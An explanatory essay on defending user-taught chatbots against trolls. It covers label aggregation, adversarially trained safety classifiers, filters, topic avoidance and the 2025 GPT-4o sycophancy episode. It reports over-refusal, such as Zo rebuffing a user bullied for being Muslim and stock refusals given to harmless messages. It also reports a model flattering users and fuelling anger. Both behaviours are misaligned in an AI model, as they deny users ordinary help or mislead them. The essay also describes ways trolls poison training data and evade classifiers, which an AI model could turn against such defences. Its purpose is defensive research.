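*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when nobody knows the true answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, calls the move from majority voting to models of this kind a milestone. Ilagan borrowed the approach from automated essay scoring, where several people grade each essay and a statistical model adjusts for how strict or lenient each grader is.

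In one of Ilagan's examples, three graders each mark some of five essays as 0 or 1. Graders 1 and 2 agree on the only essay they both mark. Grader 3 shares two essays with each of them and always gives the opposite mark. The essays therefore fall into two groups, and grader 3's marks are as useful as the other graders' for telling the groups apart.

Real labels are messier, so the program has to estimate repeatedly. It starts by roughly dividing the messages into two clusters, A and B. It then estimates how often each user marks the messages in each cluster as safe, uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each message belongs to A, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. It doesn't use the text of the messages, so it takes little compute and needs no language model.

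Ilagan illustrates the result with these probabilities:

| | Cluster A | Cluster B |
|---|---|---|
| A message belongs to the cluster | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| User 1 calls a message in it safe | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| User 2 calls a message in it unsafe | 0.65 | 0.27 |

Suppose user 1 calls a message safe and user 2 calls it unsafe, so a majority vote would be tied. Multiplying down the columns gives 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.65 = 0.414 for A and 0.3 × 0.14 × 0.27 = 0.011 for B. The probability that the message belongs to A is therefore 0.414 / (0.414 + 0.011), or about 97%. Both labels are evidence for A, even though they disagree, because user 2 usually calls the messages in A unsafe.

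### Which cluster is the safe one?

The program still can't determine whether the messages in A are safe. If they are, user 1 is a helper and user 2 is a troll, but the labels fit equally well if the messages are unsafe and the roles are reversed. Gao and Zhou assume that raters are right more than half the time on average, which fails when most of them are consistent trolls. Ilagan instead assumes that the larger cluster is the safe one. This was true of the test data, and Ilagan argues that any decent chatbot should produce safe messages more than half the time.

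That makes the method vulnerable to people who supply messages as well as labels. If a chatbot has 900 safe lessons and 100 unsafe ones, a raid that adds 900 insults leaves the unsafe lessons outnumbering the safe ones by 1,000 to 900. Even if the program sorts every lesson perfectly, it will then accept the insults, reject the safe lessons and treat the people who taught them as trolls. In SimSimi's sample of 40,152 lessons, about a quarter were offensive, so about 20,000 more insults would have put the unsafe lessons in the majority.

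A small batch can also have an unsafe majority by chance. If 30% of all messages are unsafe, about 5% of random batches of ten will contain more unsafe messages than safe ones.

The obvious remedy is to have someone trustworthy label a few messages, much like Ghasemi and Crowley's audits. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a few trusted ratings can be enough even when most raters are unreliable.

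If a tenth of the raters are reliable and agree with one another, there can be at most ten separate groups of that size, and the person in charge only has to rate enough items to tell which group to believe. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that this number of items needn't grow with the number of raters. However, each rater has to rate many items. In the proof, the number per rater rises 125-fold when the reliable share falls from a half to a tenth, though the number actually needed is probably lower.

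If the program has sorted the messages properly and there are only two clusters to name, a dozen or so messages that the developer has already judged might well be enough to name them. This would take very little curation, and users could no longer swap the names by sending large numbers of insults.

### Consistent trolls and random ones

Ilagan tested the method on 200 real messages with 50 simulated users. Five users labelled each message, so each user supplied about 20 labels. Depending on the run, 10% or 30% of the messages were unsafe, and 50% or 90% of the users were trolls. Trolls falsified 80% or 95% of their labels, reversing them in some runs and choosing them at random in others. The remaining users, called helpers, got 5% of their labels wrong.

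One experiment ran each combination 500 times and measured how many of the inferred labels were right. The other ran each combination five times, but also trained a safety classifier on the inferred labels and tested it on another 1,000 messages. Their results followed similar patterns.

When 90% of the users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, latent class analysis was highly accurate and always beat majority voting. When the same number of trolls gave random labels 95% of the time, the analysis was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than majority voting.

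Gao and Zhou's theory helps explain the difference. If a rater is right with probability *p*, the value of their labels depends on (2*p* − 1)², which is the same for someone who is right 95% of the time as for someone who is wrong 95% of the time, and zero for someone who guesses at random. The table applies this to Ilagan's trolls. Its last column is calculated from the simulation's settings, with trolls making up 90% of the users.

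| What the trolls do | Share of their labels that are right | (2*p* − 1)² | Majority votes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse 95% of labels | 5% | 0.81 | 2% |
| Reverse 80% of labels | 20% | 0.36 | 13% |
| Randomise 80% of labels | 60% | 0.04 | 74% |
| Randomise 95% of labels | 52.5% | 0.0025 | 63% |

A helper who is right 95% of the time also scores 0.81, so the most consistent trolls are as informative as the helpers once the program reverses their labels. The most random trolls are less than a three-hundredth as informative. Calling every message safe would have been right 70% or 90% of the time, so majority voting may cope with random trolls less well than it seems to.

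A troll who understood the method would therefore label at random. This would be less satisfying for the troll and would no longer get any particular insult accepted, but it would make the crowd's labels nearly useless.

### Trolls who work together

Ilagan's trolls shared habits, but each decided independently which labels to falsify. Latent class analysis relies on this independence. If five users who are each right 90% of the time agree on a message, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, the model calculates odds of 59,049 to 1 (9⁵ to 1) that they are right. If one person runs all five accounts, the odds should be only 9 to 1.

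Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, simulated raters who answered half of the items truthfully and all gave the same wrong answers to the rest. As the number of colluders grew, the accuracy of Dawid and Skene's method quickly dropped to about 50%, while that of majority voting declined more slowly. Traganitis and Giannakis therefore compare how often each pair of raters agrees and use the pattern to divide the raters into two groups. To tell which group is honest, they need either an honest majority or one rater they already trust. With one trusted rater among 60, their method beat the others for most proportions of colluders.

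The program did much worse against colluders who behaved like ordinary raters on most items. When they falsified only a few answers, it put everyone in one group and missed the attack. Trolls who lie about only one subject could therefore evade this method too.

Honest users can also make the model fail. Gao and Zhou give an example in which some raters are good at one type of item and the rest at another. If one type is much more common, Dawid and Skene's method gives most weight to the raters who are good at it, and then labels the rare type badly. Majority voting does better here. On a chatbot where most lessons are about football, the method might give too little weight to the few users who recognise a racial slur. Honest disagreement about what is offensive causes similar trouble, because the program may treat the smaller group as trolls and reverse their labels.

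### More labels and less privacy

Ilagan lacked the computing power to compare latent class analysis directly with cross-validation, but expects that cross-validation would have done worse because it also depends on a consensus. This is plausible when most teachers are consistent trolls. However, cross-validation can learn from the words of a message and needs only one label per message, while latent class analysis used 1,000 labels for 200 messages in the simulations.

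The software for latent class analysis also can't run unless there are at least twice as many messages as users and every user has used both labels. Even helpers can fail the second condition. If 10% of messages are unsafe and a helper makes mistakes on 5% of labels, the helper has about a 5% chance of marking 20 messages in a row as safe, and a 22% chance with only ten messages. The program has to drop such users, and if it drops too many it can't estimate anything. A strict limit on votes, which makes false accounts less useful, would therefore also make latent class analysis harder.

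Sharing the labelling also means showing people each other's messages. This matters little for a taught response, since its teacher meant strangers to see it. But a chatbot that imitates its users learns from private conversations, which may mention an illness or a family quarrel. The developer could remove names and other details first, but doing so might also remove the context that makes a reply offensive.

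## Which methods from centrally run chatbots still work?

A developer who can't trust a vote among users can borrow methods from chatbots that one company controls, though all of these methods depend on judgements that somebody made in advance. The most effective method in tests with human judges was a classifier that checks each reply before the user sees it. In an experiment at Facebook in 2020, it raised the share of safe replies in hostile conversations from 55% to 94%. Methods that act earlier, by screening lessons or changing how the model trains, did less well in that experiment, but they can keep the chatbot from learning an offensive lesson instead of only blocking the replies that result.

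### Word lists

The simplest way to screen a lesson is to look for forbidden words. *Let's Talk About Race* (Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor, 2018) describes wordfilter, a public list for Twitter bots. A bot that uses it discards any draft tweet containing a listed string of letters, even inside a longer word. Some listed slurs also begin innocent words, and the list's creator accepted losing "Pakistan" and "homogenous" to avoid missing any slurs. Schlesinger and colleagues object that this makes a whole country and its diaspora invisible. A chatbot with such a list would reject a helper's "I'm from Pakistan" as an answer to "Where are you from?"

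Filters based on word lists also miss most offensive language. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) asked paid workers to write offensive messages, and only 18% of the messages contained a word from a public list of English obscenities.

Stopping a model from generating listed words doesn't achieve much either, because it can still write offensive replies with other words. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, tested two lists on the original BlenderBot, a forerunner of BlenderBot 3. When the model continued conversations from Reddit, a safety classifier flagged 10.0% of its replies without a list, 9.1% with one list and 7.9% with the other.

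A word list takes almost no computing power to run, so it may be worth having to catch the crudest things users teach the chatbot. But someone has to write a list for each language and keep it up to date.

### Classifiers that learn from attacks

A safety classifier can recognise an insult that contains no listed word, but it does this best when it has been trained on similar insults. Dinan and colleagues therefore adapted a method from computer security, in which one group builds a program and another tries to break it. They started with a classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and asked paid workers for messages that the workers considered offensive but the classifier marked as safe. "Offensive" meant unsuitable for a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. The researchers repeated the following process three times: they added 1,000 such messages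 to the training data and invited workers to attack the improved classifier.

Workers could score up to five points per session, with two attempts at each point. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third, so the classifier became much harder to fool. In the first round, the successful messages were subtler than ordinary insults. In a sample of 100, none contained profanity and 19 used figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass". Among 100 messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, 13 contained profanity and 11 used figurative language.

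The researchers also trained a second classifier on 3,000 ordinary offensive messages, to check that the improvement didn't come simply from having more data. They compared the classifiers by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A classifier with a precision of 67% and a recall of 80% has an F1 of 73 out of 100. The table gives the F1 for offensive messages.

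| Test messages | Original classifier | With 3,000 ordinary messages added | With 3,000 attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83 | 82 | 78 |
| Ordinary offensive messages | 68 | 88 | 84 |
| Attacks | 0 | 42 | 68 |

The original classifier's score of zero is by design, because an attack counted as successful only if that classifier marked the message as safe. Training on attacks helped considerably against other attacks. On the Wikipedia comments, the same training raised recall from 82% to 86% but lowered precision from 85% to 71%, so the classifier gave more false alarms.

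The score of 68 probably overstates performance, because the workers had written those attacks to beat earlier versions. When they attacked the final version by adding a line to an existing conversation, their average score rose to 2.89. In one conversation, someone said they cooked on occasion but loved to read more, and the worker replied "reading the menu doesnt count", which is rude only as an answer to that remark.

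Dinan and colleagues collected 3,000 such replies and trained new classifiers on them. One that used the whole conversation reached an F1 of 66, compared with 59 for the same kind of model without the earlier messages. Adding the conversation lowered the F1 of a much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of the words, from 37 to 24. Context therefore helps only if the model can relate it to the reply. A classifier that screens taught responses should see the sentence that each one answers, and check the response again when the chatbot reuses it after a similar sentence.

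Even a fairly good classifier makes many mistakes on a large platform. On one set of ordinary insults, the classifier trained on attacks had a precision of 73% and a recall of 92%. At those rates, if it screened 100,000 lessons, of which 10,000 were offensive, it would let through 800 offensive lessons and reject about 3,400 harmless ones. That may be acceptable for a chatbot with plenty of helpers, especially if they can appeal rejections. Nobody has to read the lessons, but people had to write the attacks, label the Wikipedia comments and choose the definition of "offensive".

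### Screening the training data

A developer who retrains a model on users' conversations can first run the same kind of classifier over the text. Xu and colleagues tried two ways of filtering a large collection of Reddit posts. One removed an example if the classifier flagged either the message or the reply. The other removed everything by an author if the classifier flagged more than 12% of that author's posts.

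Removing single examples kept 70% of the data, while removing authors kept only 30%. Removing examples still produced the safer model. The classifier flagged 5.8% of its replies to Reddit conversations, compared with 11.1% after removing authors and 15.9% with no screening. Xu and colleagues suggest that many usually polite authors sometimes write something offensive, and removing authors leaves those posts in. After further training on polite conversations, the two models were about equal, at 6.8% and 6.4%, so removing authors discarded much more text for almost no benefit.

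Cercas Curry and Rieser's experiment suggested that a model trained only on clean text can still answer abuse badly, a weakness of screening that better classifiers can't fix. Xu and colleagues point out that models often copy words from the message they are answering, so a hostile user may get hostile language back.

Screening also comes too late for a model that has already learned offensive replies. The developer could return to an older version, but would lose everything useful the model had learned since. In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Offensive semantics Censorship System for Chatbots*, Cai, Han and colleagues (2022) propose making the model unlearn those replies. They trained a "censor" that scores a reply, together with the message it answers, from −1 (offensive) to 1 (normal). The chatbot generates three replies to a message, and further training uses the censor's scores to make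 offensive replies less likely. In live conversation, the censor can also pick the safest of several candidates. A developer could presumably use it to vet lessons in advance too, as Safebot does when it refuses one that resembles a flagged insult, but the paper doesn't use it that way.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 exchanges from a Chinese SimSimi collection and on tweets from Nazi accounts, both labelled by people. After ten rounds of retraining, the rate of offensive replies fell to 16.7%, compared with 58% for a version that didn't concentrate on the chatbot's first choice of reply. The paper's formula counts offensive replies per hundred normal ones, so 16.7% means about one reply in seven.

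The retraining used messages that had previously drawn offensive replies, and the test counted offensive replies to those same messages, so the experiment doesn't show how the chatbot would answer other messages. The method also made the replies less fluent, though concentrating on the first choice reduced this effect.

The figures for the censor itself are unreliable. Cai and colleagues report that it beat BERT, a much larger model, on F1. But they give BERT a precision of 82% and a recall of 89% on the SimSimi data, which would make its F1 about 85, while their table lists 61. Unlearning from a censor's scores is still a sensible idea, but it needs a better test and people to label the examples the censor learns from.

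### Building safe replies into the model

A developer can replace the reply in an offensive training example with a good one instead of deleting the example. Xu and colleagues call this "baked-in" safety. If the classifier flagged either side of a training example, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, such as "How about we talk about Paddleboarding?" The model learned when to change the subject, so it no longer needed the classifier when it talked to users. This makes a model easier to share and harder to misuse, because there is no separate filter to remove.

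The researchers tested each version on 180 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot, and three human judges assessed each reply. The original BlenderBot replied safely 55.0% of the time, and two baked-in versions raised this to 75.6% and 78.3%. Using the same classifiers as live filters worked better, with 87.2% and 83.9%, so the training had evidently passed on only part of what the classifiers could do.

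A chatbot that changed the subject was also more pleasant to talk to than one that politely evaded. When people compared the original chatbot with a version that had learned to say "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say", 60% preferred the original. When the original was compared with the version that changed the subject, the split was 54% to 46%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues also tried telling a smaller model which style to use. The "calm" setting cut flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8% on ordinary Reddit conversations but did not help with the hostile users, so testing only on ordinary conversations would have overstated its benefit. With the hostile users, human judges rated 60.0% of calm replies safe, compared with 62.2% for the model without a set style.

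### Why one stock reply wasn't enough

Three years later, many of the same researchers trained BlenderBot 3x on conversations from the public site. Xu and colleagues compared several methods on a small version with 3 billion parameters. They sorted the test conversations by hostility, and measured safety with a classifier and general quality with a reward model.

| Training method | Safe replies in the most hostile conversations | Quality score |
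|---|---|---|
| Original small model | 64.2% | 83.3% |
| Reward for replies people would like | 59.8% | 90.4% |
| The same, with a penalty for unsafe replies | 64.8% | 71.3% |
| The same reward, with one stock safe reply | 99.4% | 39.7% |
| The same reward, with varied safe replies | 99.4% | 87.7% |
| Varied safe replies, with a penalty for using them needlessly | 99.6% | 90.4% |

Rewarding replies that people would like made the model more popular but no safer, even though safety counted towards the reward. The reward also covered many other qualities, and some of the examples that earned it may have been unsafe. Adding a penalty for unsafe replies had little effect on safety and often made the model incoherent, probably because the model was trained on what to avoid but not on what to say instead.

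The stock reply was "This seems to be a sensitive subject. Can we talk about something else?" In the training data, it followed many different unsafe messages. Training makes a model more likely to produce the replies in its data, and this model could achieve that by making the stock reply more likely after almost any message, without learning what made the original messages unsafe. It therefore also gave the reply in ordinary conversations, where someone might only have mentioned a holiday.

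To prevent this, the researchers varied the wording and included something from the user's last message in the reply, so the model had to connect the refusal with a particular subject. This raised the quality score from 39.7% to 87.7%, but the model still refused too often. They then added examples of refusals to harmless messages and penalised the model for producing them. That brought the score back to 90.4% without making the model less safe.

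The penalty applies to one word, or part of a word, at a time. For each one in the unwanted reply, the training picks an alternative that has a high probability in the model at that point and makes it more probable than the unwanted one. Training on both kinds of example teaches the model when to refuse and when to carry on.

The rise from 64.2% to 99.6% is large, but no human judged the replies in this test. The classifier that scored them had also picked the unsafe training examples, so both the training and the test would have missed any kind of offence it couldn't recognise. The 2020 experiment used human judges and found a much smaller gain for baked-in replies. The newer recipe is probably better, but some of the difference between the two sets of results may come from how the researchers measured them.

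Human judges did assess the full-sized BlenderBot 3x, which learned from rewards and penalties of the same general kind. They rated 0.4% of its replies inappropriate, compared with 1.3% for BlenderBot 3. The sample came from 213 conversations that had been harmless before the judged reply, so these rates are weak evidence of how the model would respond to hostile users.

Baked-in safety requires someone to write the safe replies, though a few templates may be enough. Most of the curation is in the classifier that selects which training examples to change.

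### Blocking a reply and changing the subject

A live filter checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If either looks unsafe, the chatbot gives a different reply. This makes replies slower than building safety into the chatbot itself, because two models have to run, but the developer can improve the filter without retraining the chatbot.

Xu and colleagues' main contribution in 2020 was to train a filter on conversations between people and chatbots. Earlier classifiers were trained on messages that people wrote to each other or to a classifier. The researchers paid people to provoke several chatbots into saying something offensive and to mark each reply as safe or unsafe. Three other people checked the labels. The resulting dataset had 5,784 conversations with nearly 79,000 messages, about 40% of which were offensive. People wrote two thirds of the offensive messages.

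The table shows how BlenderBot did with different filters in the 180 hostile conversations. The last column shows how often it changed the subject when people talked to it normally.

| Filter | Replies that human judges called safe | Changes of subject in normal conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | — |
| Classifier from Dinan and colleagues | 78.2% | 4.9% |
| Newer classifier, without the chatbot conversations | 87.2% | 2.6% |
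| Classifier that also learned from the chatbot conversations | 94.4% | 0.3% |

The best filter was therefore also the least intrusive, and people found BlenderBot about as engaging with it as without it. Safety and good conversation needn't conflict if the filter is accurate. This filter had an advantage in the test, because it had been trained on conversations of the same kind, though not on the same ones.

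Changing the subject is particularly useful when the chatbot would otherwise agree with an offensive remark. When one user said they made fun of old people for being gross, BlenderBot without a filter agreed that old people were gross. With a filter, it suggested talking about the singer Gary Numan instead.

The filter failed when a harmless-looking question drew an offensive answer. When asked whether it had a least favourite country, BlenderBot replied that it lived in the United States and hated it there, and the classifier flagged neither message. Xu and colleagues also mostly did not study replies to people in distress. If someone asks whether a painkiller is safe with alcohol, changing the subject may be better than giving a wrong answer, but that person needs proper advice.

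It isn't clear that changing the subject is always the best response to abuse. Xu and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred a chatbot that apologised and showed some feeling. In another, avoiding the subject while addressing the user by name did more to prevent further abuse than showing empathy, asking for an explanation or confronting the user. Both results may be right, since the reply people like most isn't necessarily the one that best prevents further abuse.

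A live filter has to suit the people who use the chatbot. Retraining BlenderBot 3's filter on messages from the public site raised its F1 score on such messages from 51 to 98. The old score is unfairly low, though, because the test included replies that the filter had already missed.

But retraining also lowered the filter's F1 from 86 to 79 on the attacks from Dinan and colleagues' project, although its F1 hardly changed on three other public tests. Fitting the filter more closely to one group of people seems to have made it somewhat worse at recognising insults from another.

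Users can also adapt to a filter, as some of SimSimi's did by slightly altering blocked messages. In a 2023 laboratory study, Weeks and colleagues found filters much weaker against people who adapt to them. A live filter also doesn't remove the offensive lesson, so the developer has to keep the filter running for as long as people use the chatbot.

### Avoiding whole topics

Some developers try to keep the chatbot away from sensitive subjects. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise politics, religion, drugs, medical advice, and sex and relationships. They trained it on Reddit forums about each subject, so nobody had to label individual messages, but people had to choose the subjects and forums. When paid workers held conversations on each subject, the classifier recognised 88% of the messages about politics, 71% of those about medical advice and only 32% of those about sex and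 relationships.

With this topic filter alone, BlenderBot gave safe replies in 73.3% of the hostile conversations. It also changed the subject in 8% of its replies to people who were talking normally, and 63% of people preferred the original chatbot. Adding the topic filter to the best safety filter raised safe replies from 94.4% to 96.6%, a difference of four replies in a test of 180, which could be due to chance. It also raised changes of subject in normal conversation from 0.3% to 4.8%. Xu and colleagues preferred to use the safety filter alone.

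Microsoft's Zo shows how topic avoidance can limit users' conversations. The company released it in December 2016, nine months after withdrawing Tay, and programmed it to avoid politics and religion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that Zo refused to say whether Donald Trump was racist or Hillary Clinton was a crook, and declined to discuss Brexit or Black Lives Matter.

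The filter soon let an offensive reply through. In July 2017, a BuzzFeed News reporter typed the politician Sarah Palin's name, and Zo answered that it didn't discuss politics. The reporter then asked about healthcare. Zo replied, in its fourth message of the conversation, that most people "practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent", according to Neowin.

Zo had evidently recognised a politician's name but not that healthcare could be a political subject. Its reply then broke the rule on religion, and nothing stopped it. The misspelling of "Quran" would have got past a simple word list, though Microsoft hasn't said whether that was the reason. The company told BuzzFeed News that such replies were rare and that it had acted to prevent them. It also said that it had seen no coordinated attempt to corrupt Zo and that Zo's personality came from public conversations and some private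 chats, so the reply could have arisen without a troll's involvement.

Zo also refused harmless conversation. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* (2018) describes more than a year of occasional chats with it. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes" and asked what had happened, but it answered "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim" by saying it had no interest in discussing religion. It also dismissed a mention of a bar mitzvah, though it would chat about going to church. If the writer persisted with a forbidden subject, Zo eventually left the conversation with "like im better than u bye".

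These examples come from one writer and don't show how often Zo made such mistakes. The mistakes are still serious, because the filter turned away some of the people it might have been expected to protect. A teenager who complained of being bullied for being Muslim got a colder answer than one who complained of bullying without giving the reason. Shortly after Quartz contacted Microsoft, Zo became more tolerant of some words, such as the names of Iraq and Iran. Microsoft declined to explain the reaction to "bar mitzvah".

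Users may not know which subjects a company has forbidden. Xiaoice, Microsoft's Chinese chatbot, answered a mention of Trump with "I don't want to talk about it." Microsoft told Fortune (2016) that it filtered "a range of topics" but didn't name them. That filtering may help explain why Xiaoice avoided a scandal like Tay's. But when the list is secret, users can't tell whether it is meant to protect them, the company or a government.

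Topic avoidance therefore needs more curation than it seems. Choosing the subjects takes an afternoon, but somebody has to keep correcting their boundaries. The method makes most sense for a chatbot with a narrow purpose, such as controlling the lights at home, because users lose little if it won't discuss an election.

### Who curates a ready-made classifier?

A developer can download a safety classifier and use it in place of a curator to screen millions of lessons without reading any of them. But the classifier applies judgements that its makers and their paid workers have already made. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels came only from English speakers in the United States, and that labelling by agreement among several people may miss what offends a minority. A chatbot in another country would inherit these choices, along with any bias against particular dialects, and its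 users would have no say in them.

This arrangement still saves a great deal of work, because the makers label their examples once and thousands of chatbots can use the result. At Pandorabots, a company that hosts chatbots, the work grows with every lesson. Its chief executive told Quartz that a human supervisor must approve anything a user teaches before a bot will repeat it to others. The chief executive also said that trolls organised on 4chan several times to corrupt the company's chatbot Mitsuku and failed. Such review protects a chatbot well, but a popular one receives too many lessons for people to check.

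Newer moderation models such as Llama Guard (Meta, 2023) and gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI, 2025) are language models that take a written policy as part of their input. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy instead of collecting thousands of new labels. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025) covers 119 languages and dialects and has a separate label for controversial messages, whose acceptability depends on the setting. Such models should handle context and languages other than English better than a 2019 classifier trained only on English messages. But somebody has to write the policy and decide what to do with controversial messages.

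The developer also has to find out whether the classifier works on the chatbot's own conversations. BlenderBot 3's filter did well on public tests but still needed retraining once real users arrived. The developer can check a few hundred of the chatbot's lessons by hand to see what errors the classifier makes. The sample needs to include both accepted and rejected lessons, because users report only some of what the filter misses, and those whose harmless lessons it rejects may leave without complaining. The developer should repeat the check when the chatbot's users change, for instance after it has been in the news or when it starts to learn a new language.

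## Do today's AI assistants have the same problem?

A pupil who wants ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok to insult a classmate can't type in the insult and wait for the classmate to receive it, as pupils could with SimSimi. The companies behind these assistants train on many users' conversations, but in large batches, after some filtering, and usually weeks or months later. Users can affect one another faster by rating replies, by publishing text that an assistant then looks up, or by writing to a memory that several people share. In 2025, ratings probably helped make ChatGPT too agreeable, and posts on X helped make Grok antisemitic. In both cases, the company had decided how much influence to give its users.

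### What companies take from conversations

European Union law requires AI companies to publish a summary of each model's training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies must disclose whether the data included users' interactions with their products. Four companies report that it did: OpenAI in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic in *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Google in *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemini 3 Pro, and SpacexAI (formerly xAI) in *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6. OpenAI answered "no" for interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "yes" for interactions with its other products, presumably because the public hadn't used the model before its release.

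Users have some choice over whether their conversations are used for training. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on individuals' conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic asks each user to decide, a policy it announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). But if someone who has opted out gives a ChatGPT reply a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the whole conversation. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes a similar exception for feedback, which can include the last 24 hours of a user's chats. People who often rate replies may therefore have more influence on these models than people who don't.

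Lessons also take time to reach other users:

| Model | Newest training data | Release in the EU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | Under four weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Four weeks |
| Grok 4.6 | June 2026 | 12 August 2026 | Six to ten weeks |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | About ten months |

These dates apply to the newest material of any kind, so the newest conversations may be older. Google's date is a "knowledge cut-off", and Google may have collected some data after it. But even the shortest gap gives a company time to clean the data and test the model, whereas Safebot could repeat a lesson to the next person who talked to it.

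A single conversation is also a tiny part of the training text. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpacexAI each used more than ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a conversation of 1,000 tokens is less than one part in ten billion of that. Companies shape an assistant's manners in a later stage of training, which uses much less material and where a few people may have more influence. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment on this later kind of training, one user's votes lastingly changed a model.

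### How much the companies filter

The companies describe their filters only in general terms. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists hate speech, adult content and spam among what the company removes from public web pages. It doesn't specify whether OpenAI also removes them from users' conversations, though the summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the training text as a whole as filtered "for quality and safety". Google says it filters out pornographic and violent material. All four companies also describe measures against illegal content, but these won't catch most insults, which are legal.

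Some offensive conversations are worth keeping because they can improve a company's defences. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review to train the models that detect misuse.

Google also has trained reviewers read some of the conversations. They judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones for the models to learn from. Google is therefore centrally curating a sample of its users' conversations.

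Privacy rules make some methods for finding trolls harder to use. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it and doesn't combine it with that user's other conversations. This protects people who rate a reply about their health or marriage. But Ju and colleagues' best defences judged each lesson partly by the record of the user who taught it. Without such a record, one person's praise for fifty cruel jokes may appear to come from fifty people.

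Outsiders can check very little of this. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an independent assessment, grades the summaries from A+ to F. It gives the GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 Pro summaries a C+ for transparency, and the Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 summaries a C. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gave xAI no points on whether it discloses which of its products supplied the usage data it trained on. So although the companies' accounts are good evidence that they train on conversations, they are weak evidence of how well the companies remove offensive ones.

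### How approval made ChatGPT too agreeable

OpenAI has described the effect of users' ratings in unusual detail because an update went badly wrong. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also ended up "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This excessive agreement is usually called sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day.

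OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

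A small example shows how this could make a model endorse an offensive view. Suppose a user writes that people from a certain town are all thieves, and the model can either agree or politely object. The main signal gives 0.4 to agreeing and 0.9 to objecting. The approval signal, which predicts what the user will like, gives 0.8 to agreeing and 0.3 to objecting. If *w* is the weight on approval, the total reward is

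(1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × approval.

Objecting scores higher than agreeing when *w* is 0.2 (0.78 to 0.48), but agreeing scores higher when *w* is 0.6 (0.64 to 0.54). The developer's choice of weight reverses which response the model learns to prefer, even though the users are the same and no troll has interfered.

Approval is a poor guide here because the person who made the remark also rates the reply. The people from the town never see the conversation. Most of the public might find the remark offensive, but the ratings on that subject come largely from people who chose to bring it up. SimSimi avoids this weakness by having people outside the conversation label each lesson.

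A model might learn to agree with a bigot even if no one rated its answers about the town. People who give a thumbs up when it praises their poems and business plans may teach it that agreement earns good ratings. This would be the yea-sayer effect, even though the helpers rated honestly. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because more ratings cancel out random mistakes but not a preference that most raters share.

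OpenAI doesn't report that the update made GPT-4o endorse hate speech more often, or give any rate of offensive replies. The closest behaviour it describes is fuelling someone's anger. Han and colleagues found that a model trained on heart reactions sometimes penalised proper refusals. Both findings suggest that a model that generally flatters users might also endorse hatred, but this remains an inference.

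### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI tested the update on a small number of users before the full release, and they liked it. OpenAI judges such tests by ratings, which of two responses people prefer, and how much they use the product. The test measured much the same approval that the training had encouraged, so it could hardly have shown that the training had encouraged it too much. OpenAI's other automatic tests also looked good, but none of those it relied on for launch measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers, though, felt that the model was slightly off.

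OpenAI released the model anyway, and later called this "the wrong call". The cause was not the lack of a central curator, since OpenAI had people whose job was to judge the model but gave more weight to users. It has since promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when tests with users look good, which means more curation.

It is less certain how much of the trouble came from ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. In its second statement, it called the ratings an additional signal in this update. Both can be true if OpenAI had used ratings earlier in some other way. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who believed this was the first time the company had added a reward based on these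 ratings and thought that including the data at all was risky.

Outside reporting confirms the behaviour better than the cause. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes users' complaints about an obsequious model but relies on OpenAI's explanation for the cause. OpenAI called that explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part". The company had reason to look for a technical cause, but its account is more believable because it also admitted overruling its own staff, who had noticed something.

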